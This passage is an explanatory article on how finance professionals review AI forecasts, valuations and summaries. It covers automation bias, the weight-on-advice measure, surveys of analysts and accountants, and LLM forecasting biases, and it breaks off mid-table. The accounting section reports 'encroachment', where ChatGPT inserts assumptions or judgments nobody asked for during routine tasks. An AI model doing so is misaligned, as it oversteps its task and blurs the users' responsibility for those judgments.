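# Human oversight of AI-generated financial forecasts and valuations: what studies show about reliance and error

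## AI forecasts and valuations, the people who check them, and how reliance is measured

Human oversight of AI in finance means that a person checks an AI system's forecast or valuation and can correct, reject or approve it before anyone uses it. A forecast estimates a future figure, such as a company's earnings per share (its profit divided by the number of its shares). A valuation estimates what an asset, such as a company, share or building, is worth today. Many finance professionals now start from an AI system's estimate and have to decide how far to follow it. Researchers use the term "reliance" for how far a person's final judgment follows the AI's output, whether or not that output is right.

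### Kinds of AI output

The oldest kind of output is a bare number from a statistical or machine-learning model. In a typical case, *Earnings Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) compared a neural network's earnings forecasts with the analysts' latest average forecast, a regression model and a "random walk", which carries past earnings forward. Property valuers get the same kind of output from an automated valuation model (AVM), which estimates a building's price from data. A reviewer has little reasoning to read in such a number but can check the model's record of forecast error, the gap between forecast and outcome, which analysts often scale by share price or by the spread of other analysts' forecasts.

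A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, can read company filings, produce a numerical forecast and write the accompanying research. Like professional equity reports, the AI reports in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) contained an analyst note, a description of the business, a recommendation, an investment thesis and the main risks. OpenAI's Deep Research tool split the job into numerical work (past statements, forecasts, valuation) and qualitative work (competitive position, risks, use of capital), then looped through planning, searching, reading, extracting, synthesising and verifying. The software does this verification itself, and a human reviewer separately checks the draft's claims, citations and figures, any of which may be wrong.

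AI agents, which are LLMs that work through many steps with software tools, can go further and deliver a working financial model. Deep Research is already an agent of sorts, so the distinction is loose. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 24 agents three years of a company's accounts and asked for an eleven-sheet workbook with live formulas, a short investment memo and a file linking each key assumption to a source. For most companies, the workbook had to include a discounted cash flow (DCF) valuation, which adds up expected future cash flows, each reduced for time and risk. Human experts need eight to ten hours to build a DCF model, according to an earlier benchmark cited in the paper.

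Errors in a linked model carry through to later calculations, so a wrong figure for last year's revenue affects the projections, the cash flows based on them, and the value per share. A workbook can also be useless even if it passes nearly all its checks. One in the test passed 96%, but its balance sheet did not balance in any of the five forecast years.

### Who does the checking

Sell-side analysts work at banks and brokers and publish earnings forecasts, target prices and recommendations for investors, so a mistake they miss reaches clients. Buy-side analysts work for investors such as funds, and their research stays inside the firm, where a mistake can lead to a bad purchase. In an ordinary company, the financial planning and analysis (FP&A) team prepares budgets and forecasts, and the chief financial officer presents them to the board.

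Auditors examine estimates that management has already put into the accounts, and they may have had no part in choosing the AI system used to produce them. Valuers give a formal, signed opinion of what a property or business is worth.

Suppose an FP&A analyst receives an AI forecast that revenue will grow by 8%. The analyst can accept it, or first verify it by tracing it back to the order book. If a large customer is about to leave, the analyst might make a judgmental adjustment, cutting the figure to 6%. The analyst can also override the forecast by rejecting it and entering their own figure. An analyst who lacks the knowledge or authority to decide should escalate, say to the chief financial officer or whoever maintains the model.

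### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output with too little checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which separates two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a reviewer reads only the lines that an AI tool has highlighted and overlooks a contract counted twice further down. In a commission error, the person follows the system's wrong advice. For example, a reviewer enters the AI's tax rate even though the filing they have open gives a different one.

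*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a medical experiment with software alerts rather than an LLM, found both kinds of error. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. Most notably, when the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group that had no software. These effects may not be the same size in finance.

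Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, trace both errors back to aviation and monitoring work with conventional automation, and find growing evidence of automation bias with generative AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act mentions. They also warn that measures against it can go too far and teach people to discount AI output they should have used.

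That opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means discounting or rejecting an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), people may keep to their own, often worse, intuition after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. But *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) cites both work in which people backed away from an algorithm after watching it err and work in which they preferred algorithmic advice. Task difficulty and the person's knowledge of AI both influence which tendency prevails (*Bias in the Loop*, 2025), so the same analyst could plausibly show both.

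Anchoring occurs when a number a person has already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. An analyst who sees the AI's forecast of 5.00 before forming a view may still estimate close to 5.00 after trying to think independently, so anchoring doesn't require much trust in the AI. Analysts can also anchor on their own first estimates. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists this attachment among the reasons people make too little use of advice.

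### Following the AI can be right

When a reviewer accepts nearly everything an AI produces, the acceptance rate alone cannot show whether the reviewer is careless or the AI is very good. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give the example of users who follow every suggestion from an accurate system. These users get better results, but they are only complying. Appropriate reliance requires people to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

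There are four possible cases. The names in the table are those that Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*.

| | The person follows the AI | The person does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Correct adherence: a good figure goes through | Detrimental overriding: a good figure is lost (under-reliance) |
| **The AI is wrong** | Detrimental adherence: an error goes through (over-reliance) | Corrective overriding: the person stops an error |

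Good oversight leads people to follow the AI more often when it is right and override it more often when it is wrong. A change in the review process that makes people follow the AI more in all cases helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Mishra and colleagues saw this with 240 online participants judging used-car prices, who followed the AI more when its photo-based and specification-based assessments visibly agreed, although that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

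The table does not cover every case. A reviewer can reject a bad forecast and replace it with another bad one, or the person and the AI can have the same answer from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) leaves cases of initial agreement out of its reliance measures, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or just agreed with it. Most experiments therefore record the person's first answer before showing the AI's, as 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review did. The same review found that 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so the measures come largely from people who are not professionals in finance or any other field.

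### Weight on advice

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can count how often people agree with the AI, or how often they switch to its answer, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction. Forecasts and valuations are numbers, and a person can move part of the way. The usual measure is therefore the weight on advice:

**weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)**

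A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that the person adopted it outright.

In an invented example, an analyst forecasts earnings per share of 4.00, sees the AI's forecast of 5.00, and moves to 4.80. The weight on advice is (4.80 − 4.00) ÷ (5.00 − 4.00), or 0.8. The company then reports 4.20. The analyst's first forecast was off by 0.20 and the final one by 0.60, so following the AI tripled the error.

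Had the company reported 4.90, the same move with the same weight would have cut the error from 0.90 to 0.10. The weight doesn't show whether moving was wise, because it measures only how far the analyst moved.

The example also shows that "right" and "wrong" are hard to apply to numerical forecasts. At an outcome of 4.20, the AI missed by 0.80, four times as much as the analyst, and most people would call it wrong. But the AI's forecast was on the same side of the analyst's first forecast as the outcome, so any weight between 0 and 0.4 would have improved on that first forecast, and a weight of 0.2 would have matched the outcome exactly. A study that sorts numerical advice into the four cases therefore has to define "right", for instance as closer to the outcome than the person's first estimate.

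In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, the decision maker weighs each source by its perceived precision. With a single adviser, the weight on advice is σ₀² ÷ (σ₀² + σ_A²), where σ₀ and σ_A are what the person believes to be the typical sizes of their own and the adviser's errors. If the two are equal, the weight is 0.5. If the analyst believes the AI's typical error is half as large as their own, the weight is 0.8, as in the example. So the analyst who moved to 4.80 may have reasoned well but held a mistaken belief about the AI, or held a correct belief and been unlucky in this case.

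People usually move less than halfway from their own estimate towards the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, covering advice in general and not only from AI. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Bailey and colleagues note that moving halfway would be sensible where the advice is well meant and the two estimates are independent. In finance, they may not be independent. An LLM that draws on the same broker notes as the analyst may share the analyst's mistakes, and averaging the two estimates then gains little.

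The measure also has technical faults. It is negative when someone moves away from the advice, and it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work, points out. When the two are close, it can become very large. An analyst who first estimates 4.00, sees an AI forecast of 4.02, and settles on 4.10 for unrelated reasons gets a weight of 5. Averages can also mislead, a problem that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* discusses. A mean of 0.5 may describe a group in which everyone moves halfway to the advice, or one in which half ignore the AI and half copy it.

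### Why outcomes make oversight hard to judge

All of this scoring requires knowing whether the AI was right, and in finance that takes a long time to find out. A forecast of next year's earnings can't be checked until next year's accounts are available. A DCF valuation depends on cash flows many years away, and a building may not sell for decades after it is valued. By then the AI system, and quite possibly the reviewer, will have changed.

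A forecast's accuracy depends partly on luck. A careful forecast can miss badly because a factory burns down, and one with a broken formula can match the outcome by chance. One result is therefore weak evidence of how good the review was, and even a long record may be weaker evidence than people expect. *Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (2026) randomly reassigned equity analysts' forecast errors among analysts within each firm, year and horizon. The real spread of accuracy between analysts looked much like the shuffled one, apart from a weak signal at the extreme top. The forecasts also shared a persistent optimistic bias, which ranking analysts against one another would not reveal.

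Laux and Ruschemeier describe the same difficulty from a legal perspective. They note that it will rarely be possible to prove from a single decision that automation bias affected it, and that the unbiased answer may be impossible to establish.

A valuation may have no single right answer that it can later be checked against. Lu and colleagues compared models that different professionals had built for the same company. None of the 14 pairs that used accounts from the same year agreed on the share price to within 10%. Across all same-company pairs, the median price gap was 25%. The professionals agreed far more often on the risk-free interest rate, which anyone can look up, than on the company's overall discount rate, which takes judgment. A reviewer can check right away whether past figures match the filings and whether the balance sheet balances, but the best available test of a growth rate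 or discount rate may be whether it falls within the range that other competent professionals would use.

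## What analysts and finance teams report doing with AI output

Sell-side analysts most often give AI company filings and past figures, which a reviewer can check right away. For *Artificial Intelligence in the equity research industry*, Christ, Kim and Yip (2025) surveyed 190 of these analysts at 140 investment firms, then interviewed more than a dozen. They don't say when they collected the answers, but they date the article's working paper to 2024, so the answers probably describe AI tools from 2024 or earlier.

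### Sell-side analysts use AI for summaries more than forecasts

Of the 190 analysts, 58% used AI at least "a little". The average answer was 1.77 on a scale from 1 (none at all) to 5 (a great deal). If "a little" counts as 2, those who used AI averaged about 2.3, so the typical user used it lightly. The analysts planned to increase their use only slightly.

| What the analysts use AI for | Number of analysts (of 190) |
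|---|---|
| Summarising written text | 56 |
| Collecting text, image or audio data | 37 |
| Identifying topics such as risk factors or legal actions | 25 |
| Analysing trends | 24 |
| Analysing sentiment | 20 |
| Generating new ideas | 14 |
| Drafting client reports or memos | 13 |
| Administrative or compliance tasks | 13 |
| Developing a new forecast or estimation model | 11 |
| Developing independent stock recommendations | 6 |

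Fewer than 3% of the analysts said they used AI primarily to develop independent forecasts. The table lists 11 analysts, about 6%, who used it to develop a forecast or estimation model. This figure may be higher because it includes analysts for whom this is a secondary use.

One analyst interviewed reported using AI to forecast company earnings and piloting another tool for product prices. The others thought AI wasn't yet good enough to forecast earnings, but they may have underrated it. Christ and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) in which GPT-4 correctly predicted earnings changes from companies' financial statements in 60% of cases, compared with 53% for the analysts' consensus. But analysts also have to explain their forecasts to clients, and greater accuracy doesn't help much with that.

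AI can also affect forecasts that analysts consider their own. Suppose an analyst reads an AI summary of a company's earnings call and then enters a revenue forecast by hand. If the summary leaves out a warning about weak orders, the forecast will probably be too high. The analyst would truthfully say that AI didn't produce the forecast, so a reviewer who checks only "AI forecasts" would not check it.

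Bertomeu and colleagues (2025), whose study Christ and colleagues summarise, offer some evidence that AI influences analysts' forecasts. Italy banned ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023. During the ban, AI-generated text became rarer in Italian analysts' reports, and analysts who had used ChatGPT before the ban made less accurate earnings forecasts. ChatGPT had apparently been helping them, though the ban alone can't show whether it helped with summaries, drafting or the numbers themselves. If analysts rely on it, errors in its output could also make their forecasts less accurate.

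### How the analysts check

Some of the analysts had caught AI tools summarising information incorrectly. They concluded that they should use these tools cautiously and test new ones thoroughly before adopting them.

Testing a tool before adopting it is sensible, but it doesn't replace checking the tool's output afterwards. A summariser that handled last quarter's calls well can still get this quarter's wrong, especially if a company changes how it reports its results. The article doesn't report how often analysts go back to the original call or filing after a tool passes its test.

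One interviewee checked whether an AI system would accurately summarise the recommendations in their own research report. Clients increasingly read research through such systems, so an investor may get an inaccurate summary of a correct report. Another analyst used AI for part of the review, checking that a report's style met company rules, which can otherwise take days or weeks of editing.

The survey helps explain why analysts struggle to find time to check AI output. The most common benefit, named by 63 analysts, was less work or lower cost, and 48 named more timely analysis. Only 17 named more accurate estimates or forecasts, which is about 9% of the sample, or closer to 15% of those who use AI. Accuracy or bias worried 105 analysts, or 55%. These analysts mainly want AI to save time, but checking for errors, their main worry, uses up some of that time. Many interviewees also said they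 lacked the time even to look into new tools.

Only 17% of the analysts had received any AI training from their firm in the past two years. Analysts who had been trained, and those who knew some programming, used AI more. This doesn't show that they checked its output better, and the training may have gone to people who were already keen to use AI. The team itself made decisions about AI for 27% of respondents, a central group did for 25%, and 28% had a mix of the two. Firms that made these decisions more centrally used AI less, possibly because a central group doesn't know the analysts' work well enough to find good uses for it.

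Some of this light use has causes other than algorithm aversion. Christ and colleagues offer a social explanation, drawing on interviews with analysts that Millo, Spence and Valentine conducted for their book *Inertia* (2025). Analysts arrange meetings between investors and company managers, and they get much of their information through relationships. An analyst whose clients pay for that access has less reason to adopt a new research tool, however accurate it is. Analysts were more willing to adopt software that tracks their dealings with clients. Shanthikumar and Yoo also drew on interviews with analysts for their framework in *Beyond Automation*, which likewise treats gathering information as a large part of the analyst's value.

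### Corporate finance teams

For a master's thesis at Kaunas University of Technology in Lithuania, Čirvinskaitė (2026) interviewed six finance specialists about forecasting inside companies. The thesis, *Didžiųjų duomenų ir ekspertinių įžvalgų integravimas į dirbtinio intelekto finansinių prognozių sprendimus* (on integrating big data and expert insights into AI financial forecasting), draws on interviews of 40 to 80 minutes with a head of financial analysis, a business controller, an analyst with more than 20 years' experience, a finance director in aircraft maintenance and two people in financial control. It has not been peer reviewed, and six people can't represent a profession, but they describe their routines in useful detail.

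None of the six interviewees described having AI produce the company's forecast. They used it to analyse markets, sort news, archive documents or get help with a database query. Their forecasts came mostly from historical data and statistical models, which people then corrected. The interviews therefore show how finance teams check a forecast from any source, and why the interviewees would hesitate to accept one from an AI.

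The business controller at an international transport company described a monthly cycle. The team compares its last forecast with the actual result and looks for the assumption that failed. It then recalculates the next twelve months, a method called a rolling forecast. Finance staff also ask each department what might turn out differently from the past. In transport, they discuss figures such as revenue per kilometre, repair costs per day and the price of insurance.

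Some of this information never reaches a database. The experienced analyst said that a forecast needs input from the sales manager who deals with the customer, for example about negotiations in progress. The finance director in aircraft maintenance said that certificates, audits and customers' decisions could disrupt a plan. A reviewer who looks only at an AI system's calculation will miss this information.

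The analyst also described budgets that went through "a hundred versions". Managers wanted to examine every component of a forecast and would not accept a figure as right just because the AI had produced it. Such questioning can expose a weak assumption, but it can also lead managers to prefer a forecast that is easy to explain over one that is more accurate. The interviews don't show how often that happens.

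The controller described a check that failed to catch missing costs. A system fault had left them out of the historical data, and the team built its budget on the incomplete figures. It discovered the gap only during the year, when the costs appeared in the results. Comparing the budget with the data would not have revealed the gap, because the two agreed. Someone would have had to notice that a cost was missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong figure.

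Comparing forecasts with actual figures each month lets these teams find out sooner than most valuers can how accurate they were. They can check a forecast of next month's fuel costs within weeks. By then, managers may already have hired staff or ordered vehicles based on it, so the comparison helps more with the next forecast than with the current one.

Most of the six interviewees considered human judgment essential, and the head of financial analysis said that errors cost too much to trust an AI with the work. But the specialist from a telecommunications company said her organisation had practically stopped using expert insights in forecasts because they were often wrong. Čirvinskaitė did not measure forecast error with and without the experts' corrections, so the thesis doesn't show who is right. The interview guide may also have encouraged support for human judgment, because it included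 a question about how important expert insights were, followed by a model that combined them with AI.

Managers who want to examine every component depend on how explainable the system is. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed twenty finance professionals, including executives, about explainable AI, methods that show people how a model reached its result. They argue that firms must weigh accuracy against explainability, but that regulation, budgets and the required response time also restrict what they can use. A finance manager may therefore have to review a forecast from a system that somebody else chose for its cost or speed. In Christ and colleagues' survey, 49 analysts named the difficulty of explaining how a model generates its insights as a problem.

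### Accountants as a neighbouring profession

*Understanding the Impact of Generative AI on Professional Judgement in Accounting* (2025) draws on workplace observation and interviews at a mid-sized British accounting firm, where the accountants mainly used ChatGPT. *Generative AI in Accounting and Auditing*, a blog post from the same project, identifies the firm as Beever and Struthers and reports 22 interviews. Accountants mostly record and examine what has already happened, so their experience applies only partly to forecasting.

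The study sorts what the accountants did into four modes: human-led, AI-moderated, encroachment and non-use. One axis of this classification runs from explicit knowledge, which people can write down, to tacit knowledge, which they have from experience. The other is how critically or instrumentally the person uses the AI.

Encroachment, in which ChatGPT makes assumptions or qualitative evaluations while doing a routine task, matters most for review. According to the blog post, it blurs who is responsible for those judgments. For example, an accountant might ask for a summary of a property lease and get one that adds that the tenant will probably renew. This is an accounting judgment, because whether renewal is likely enough to count can change the liability in the accounts. An accountant who compares the summary with the lease will find the renewal clause and may let the sentence through,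 although the lease doesn't show what the tenant intends to do.

The University of Manchester's *Helping accountants use generative AI responsibly and effectively*, on the same project, warns that summaries may also lose crucial context. To notice this, an accountant has to read the original document or already know what it should contain. Accountants build that knowledge through client meetings, on-site fieldwork and mentoring, which software doesn't replace.

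The accountants also used AI to test their own thinking, organise information and explore other lines of reasoning. A member of the research team called it a "sparring partner". This may help an accountant who already has a view and wants to hear objections. The researchers also saw a risk that people would ask the AI for feedback they used to get from a colleague. The firm could then lose a second human check without anyone deciding to remove it.

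The project led to a report by Chai, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) for the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Scotland (ICAS), in *Shaping the Profession*. Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI cannot replace human judgement in accounting, ICAS study shows* gives the main figures, from 50 interviews, four case studies and surveys of more than 200 accounting professionals. Routine work dominated, as with the equity analysts, with 53% using generative AI to write emails and edit text, 46% to summarise meetings or documents, and 33% to help with spreadsheets or other software. Most (72%) worried about errors or incorrect decisions.

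Seventy-four percent said AI made their tasks faster, but only 22% reported a substantial increase in their overall work rate. Part of that gap might come from time spent checking the output, and part might come from using AI on small tasks, since writing emails faster doesn't shorten an audit by much. The published figures don't separate these two effects.

ICAS is a professional body for accountants, and people from the accounting firm worked on the project, so both have an interest in concluding that human judgment remains essential. The conclusion may still be right, but "essential" is a strong word when the evidence comes mostly from what accountants at one firm said about their own work.

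### Records of what accountants did

Choi and Xie (2025), in *Human + AI in Accounting*, surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized companies that used AI accounting software. Their registered trial of the technology ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The software mostly did bookkeeping. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, it took over repetitive tasks such as deciding whether to classify a payment as travel or office supplies.

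The software also gave each recommendation a confidence score, a measure of how reliable it was likely to be. CFO Dive reports that experienced accountants tended to intervene more often than less experienced colleagues when a recommendation's score was low. The experienced accountants concentrated their effort on those recommendations rather than distrusting the AI across the board, and they also gained more from using it.

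Checking mainly the outputs with low confidence scores works only if low scores go with errors, because accountants who do this would miss mistakes with high scores. In some of the extra interventions, accountants may also have replaced correct output with errors. A misclassified payment is also much easier to recognise than a bad forecast, since the invoice usually shows what the payment was for, while an analyst who sees a low score on a five-year growth rate has no comparable document to check.

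The survey sample was far from random. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economics blog post about the study, reports that nine of the 277 accountants worked for a firm that partnered with the researchers, and that almost all the others used that firm's software. The sample therefore probably included few people who had tried such software and given it up.

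### Investors who read the summary instead

A Brunswick Group survey, covered in Axios' *How institutional investors are using AI in investment research* (2026), found that 54% of institutional investors considered AI outputs an important part of their research. In the same survey, 46% said they were more likely to skip earnings calls and review AI-generated summaries, and four in ten trusted AI summaries of financial content as much as those written by the sell-side.

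An investor who skips the call also gives up an easy way to check the summary. The transcript may be available, but reading it uses up much of the time saved. Trusting AI and sell-side summaries equally could be reasonable if they are equally accurate, but the survey didn't test this. The two may not be independent, because sell-side analysts also use AI to summarise text, so an investor who compares an AI summary with an analyst's note may be comparing two AI summaries.

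"More likely to skip" describes an intention or a general impression, and observed behaviour has sometimes been the opposite. Christ and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues of investment firms that had automated the collection of earnings information and regulatory filings. Analysts at those firms spent more time on activities such as attending earnings calls. Both findings can be true, because automating the collection of filings gives analysts more time for calls, while an AI summary of a call can substitute for attending it.

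Brunswick advises companies on communications, so it benefits when companies believe they need help keeping up with changes in investors' habits. Another survey of institutional investors, by the Center for Audit Quality and KRC Research, had a similar result. Cooley's *How Institutional Investors Are Using AI for Investment Decisions* reports that 68% made extensive or moderate use of AI in research and decision-making. The Center represents audit firms, which benefit when investors care about reliable information. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 58% of sell-side analysts, because "at least a little" is a much lower bar than "moderate".

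### Software vendors' surveys

Two 2026 surveys asked about checking and error, both sponsored by companies that sell software to the kinds of people they surveyed. Datarails, which makes planning and reporting software, surveyed 270 finance leaders and found that checking took up about 26% of the work week. Macabacus, which sells spreadsheet and presentation tools to bankers and finance teams, reported that 62% of its respondents believed an AI error had reached a client or decision-maker.

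A vendor has good reason to publish figures like these, because reports of slow checking and missed errors make a product that promises fewer errors look like a better purchase. The sample of 270 leaders is also fairly small, and people who choose to answer a software company's questions about AI may have stronger views on it, or more trouble with it, than those who don't.

The Macabacus figure measures how many people believe that at least one error got through, not how often errors occur. Someone who handles thousands of AI outputs a year needs to know of only one error to be included, and a single mistake that ten colleagues remember can be counted ten times. The figure does suggest that known failures are common enough for many people to have heard of one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that review catches nearly everything.

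Junior respondents were more confident than senior ones. They may have seen fewer errors, or their seniors may have corrected the errors without telling them. The pattern fits Choi and Xie's finding that experienced accountants intervene more, but seniors may simply know the newer tools less well. A firm that asks its juniors to do the first check of AI output should find out which explanation applies.

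### Errors that nobody reports

People can report only the errors they notice. For example, two teams might each receive 100 AI summaries a month, with an error in ten of them. The first team checks every summary against its source and finds nine of the errors, while the second skims them and finds two. In a survey of how many errors teams encounter, the second team would appear to have the better AI system, even though it let through eight wrong summaries and the first team let through only one.

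Reported worries have the same problem. The 55% of analysts who are concerned about accuracy may have caught many mistakes, or may only have read that AI tends to invent facts. An analyst who isn't worried may have an excellent tool or may not be checking for errors.

It is just as hard to tell whether people check as much as they say. A finance professional who tells a researcher that they don't verify their figures is admitting to poor work, so most will say they do. "Checking" can also mean very different amounts of effort. One person might read an AI draft to see if it sounds plausible, while another traces each number to the filing. Both could truthfully say they had reviewed it and include the time in their 26% of the week.

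People may also understate how much they use AI. One analyst told Christ and colleagues that shortly after he visited the ChatGPT website, his boss emailed him to ask how he was using it. The firm may only have wanted to learn from him, since some employers track heavy users to find good uses for AI. But such an email could well make an employee more careful about what they disclose, and reviewers can't give AI work special attention if they don't know which work involved AI.

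Software records, like those Choi and Xie analysed, avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on memory or honesty. They can show that an accountant changed an entry, and the system's confidence at the time. They show much less about unchanged entries, because an accountant who checked a correct entry leaves the same record as one who never looked at it.

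## Deciding which AI outputs need the closest check

Researchers can have an AI system make hundreds of forecasts and compare them with what happened, which can catch errors that users overlook. Their tests have found errors that recur in predictable kinds of forecasts, such as those for stocks that have just risen. A reviewer with forty outputs and time to check ten can start with those kinds.

### Forecasts that follow the recent past

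Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o twelve weeks of returns for ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank them by their return in the following week. They did this for 1,283 contests that people had already entered on Forcerank, a stock-ranking website. Both GPT-4o and the people ranked a stock higher if it had recently risen. GPT-4o gave the latest week more than ten times the weight of the week before, compared with about three times for people. Returns tended to reverse in the short term, so the stocks GPT-4o ranked higher tended to have lower returns the following week.

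Chen and colleagues think this extrapolation probably comes from training text, which contains people's reasoning about markets along with their mistakes. They tried prompts telling GPT-4o to reason step by step, use a statistical model and avoid known biases, but the most effective prompt reduced the extrapolation by only about 30%. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, a Markus' Academy summary of a talk by Green, reports that the models showed these biases even though they could answer questions about the underlying research.

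Company forecasts might have the same problem. When Chen and colleagues relabelled the returns as quarterly changes in cash flow, GPT-4o extrapolated almost as before. But the numbers were still stock returns, which tend to reverse. Extrapolation is a mistake only if the trend doesn't last, and revenue from five-year contracts may well continue at last quarter's level. An FP&A reviewer should therefore look first at forecasts that follow an unusual period, such as a quarter with one very large order.

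GPT-4o's forecasts were also too high. For 500 randomly chosen combinations of stock and month, it received up to ten years of monthly returns and forecast the next month's return. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, but the stocks had averaged 1.38% a month in the past and returned an average of 1.12% in the months it was forecasting. Compounded over a year, 2.0% a month is about 27%, and 1.12% is about 14%.

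Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Its ranges contained the return about 69% of the time. Returns were above the range 19% of the time and below it 11% of the time, so the forecasts understated how often a stock does extremely well, even though they were too optimistic on average. Company executives did much worse in an earlier survey, where their ranges for the whole market's return contained it only 36% of the time. By comparison, ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of each stock's past returns contained the actual return 78% of the time. A reviewer can compute that range in a spreadsheet and look more closely at any AI range that is much narrower.

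Some studies find that LLMs follow trends, but *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites work in which they favoured contrarian strategies, which bet against the recent trend. Which way a model leans may depend on whether the user asks for a number or for a choice between strategies. A firm can't assume its own system leans the way GPT-4o did, but it can check by comparing a few dozen of the system's past forecasts with the outcomes.

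### Companies with little news in the training data

*When LLMs Go Abroad* (Cao, Wang and Yi, 2026) compared forecasts for Chinese companies from US-based ChatGPT and China-based DeepSeek. It found that ChatGPT's price and earnings forecasts were more optimistic and significantly less accurate, and that its descriptions of the businesses were more positive. The study covered roughly 5,000 companies, according to Boing Boing's post *Harvard: ChatGPT has a "foreign bias" on stock picks*, which cites the *Harvard Business Review*. The post also reports that ChatGPT's price forecasts were 12.5% higher than DeepSeek's and its errors were 13% larger.

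The bias seems to have arisen because ChatGPT's training data contained little of the negative coverage that Chinese media had published about these companies. The bias was larger for companies with a larger gap in news coverage between the two countries, and smaller for those also listed abroad. When Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Chinese news along with the question, the bias disappeared. This is good evidence that the bias came from missing information rather than from how ChatGPT processed the information it had.

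A reviewer can often tell in advance which companies have this problem, because it depends on the company, not the AI's answer. Forecasts for foreign companies without much international coverage deserve an early check, which can begin with whether the AI had access to local news. If the missing news is mostly good, the forecast will probably be too low rather than too high. Small domestic companies might have similar gaps, though Cao and colleagues didn't test them. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* also cites evidence that LLMs favour the stocks of large companies.

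Comparing the AI's forecast with other analysts' forecasts may not reveal the bias. The slides for *When LLMs Go Abroad* (Wang, Cao and Yi, 2026) list spillover into human analysts' work as one of the bias's consequences. If the other analysts also used ChatGPT, their forecasts may be too optimistic for the same reason.

### Summaries that change the conclusion

Summarising is the most common use of AI among sell-side analysts, and a summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, measured how often this changes an investment view. They used about 300 earnings calls and about 300 quarterly filings from the largest US companies in 2025, taking from each filing only the section in which managers discuss the results. Two LLMs judged each company bearish, neutral or bullish (close to sell, hold or buy), first from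 that text and then from an AI summary about 4% as long.

An LLM can give different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran the models on the full text a second time to see how often the view changed without a summary.

| Share of documents for which the view changed | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading of the full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
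| Ordinary AI summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from a prompt that asked for context | 21.2% | 22.1% |

Summarising changed the view more often than a second reading did, by about 24 percentage points for filings and 19 for calls. Even summaries with 40 bullet points changed it more often than a second reading.

The summaries tended to keep headline results and drop the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret them. Such context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. In one earnings call, Lockheed Martin's managers said that a possible large project was fluid and not yet quantifiable, and that they couldn't rule out further charges on older programmes. A summary that mentions the project without these warnings would make the company look safer than its managers had described it.

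To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues took the filings where the view had changed and added the missing context back to the summaries. This restored the original view in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of other facts. Missing context matters, but most of the changes must also have another cause. One such cause is the choice of summarising model. Some models moved the views towards bearish and others towards bullish, and any two of them led to different views for about one document in four. *Bloated Disclosures* (2023), an earlier study of ChatGPT, found a more regular pattern in which summaries of positive documents became more positive and summaries of negative ones more negative.

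A changed view isn't always worse, because the view from the full text may have been wrong. Lee and colleagues report some evidence on this from a commercial forecasting product. Its forecasts matched later stock returns less well with ordinary summaries than with the full documents, but 8.3% better with summaries from a more careful method. In that method, two models each write a summary, and an AI agent checks their disagreements against the source. The paper doesn't name the product or give the underlying correlations, and several of its authors work for AI companies or investment firms, so these results need independent confirmation.

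No human analysts took part, and a person reading a summary might notice a missing caveat or might be misled even more easily by fluent prose. Still, reviewers have good reason to check summaries of long filings before those of short calls, especially if a recommendation depends on the summary. The prompt that asked for context is also worth adopting, since it cut the changes for filings by a third and raised the cost of summarising all 300 filings only from $6.69 with the ordinary prompt to $8.06.

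### Reasoning errors in stock recommendations

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026), who work at Spain's securities regulator, examined how AI recommendations went wrong. Every month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 stocks in Spain's main index. They sorted the mistakes into four classes. The last column of the table suggests what would reveal each example.

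| Where the error arises | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
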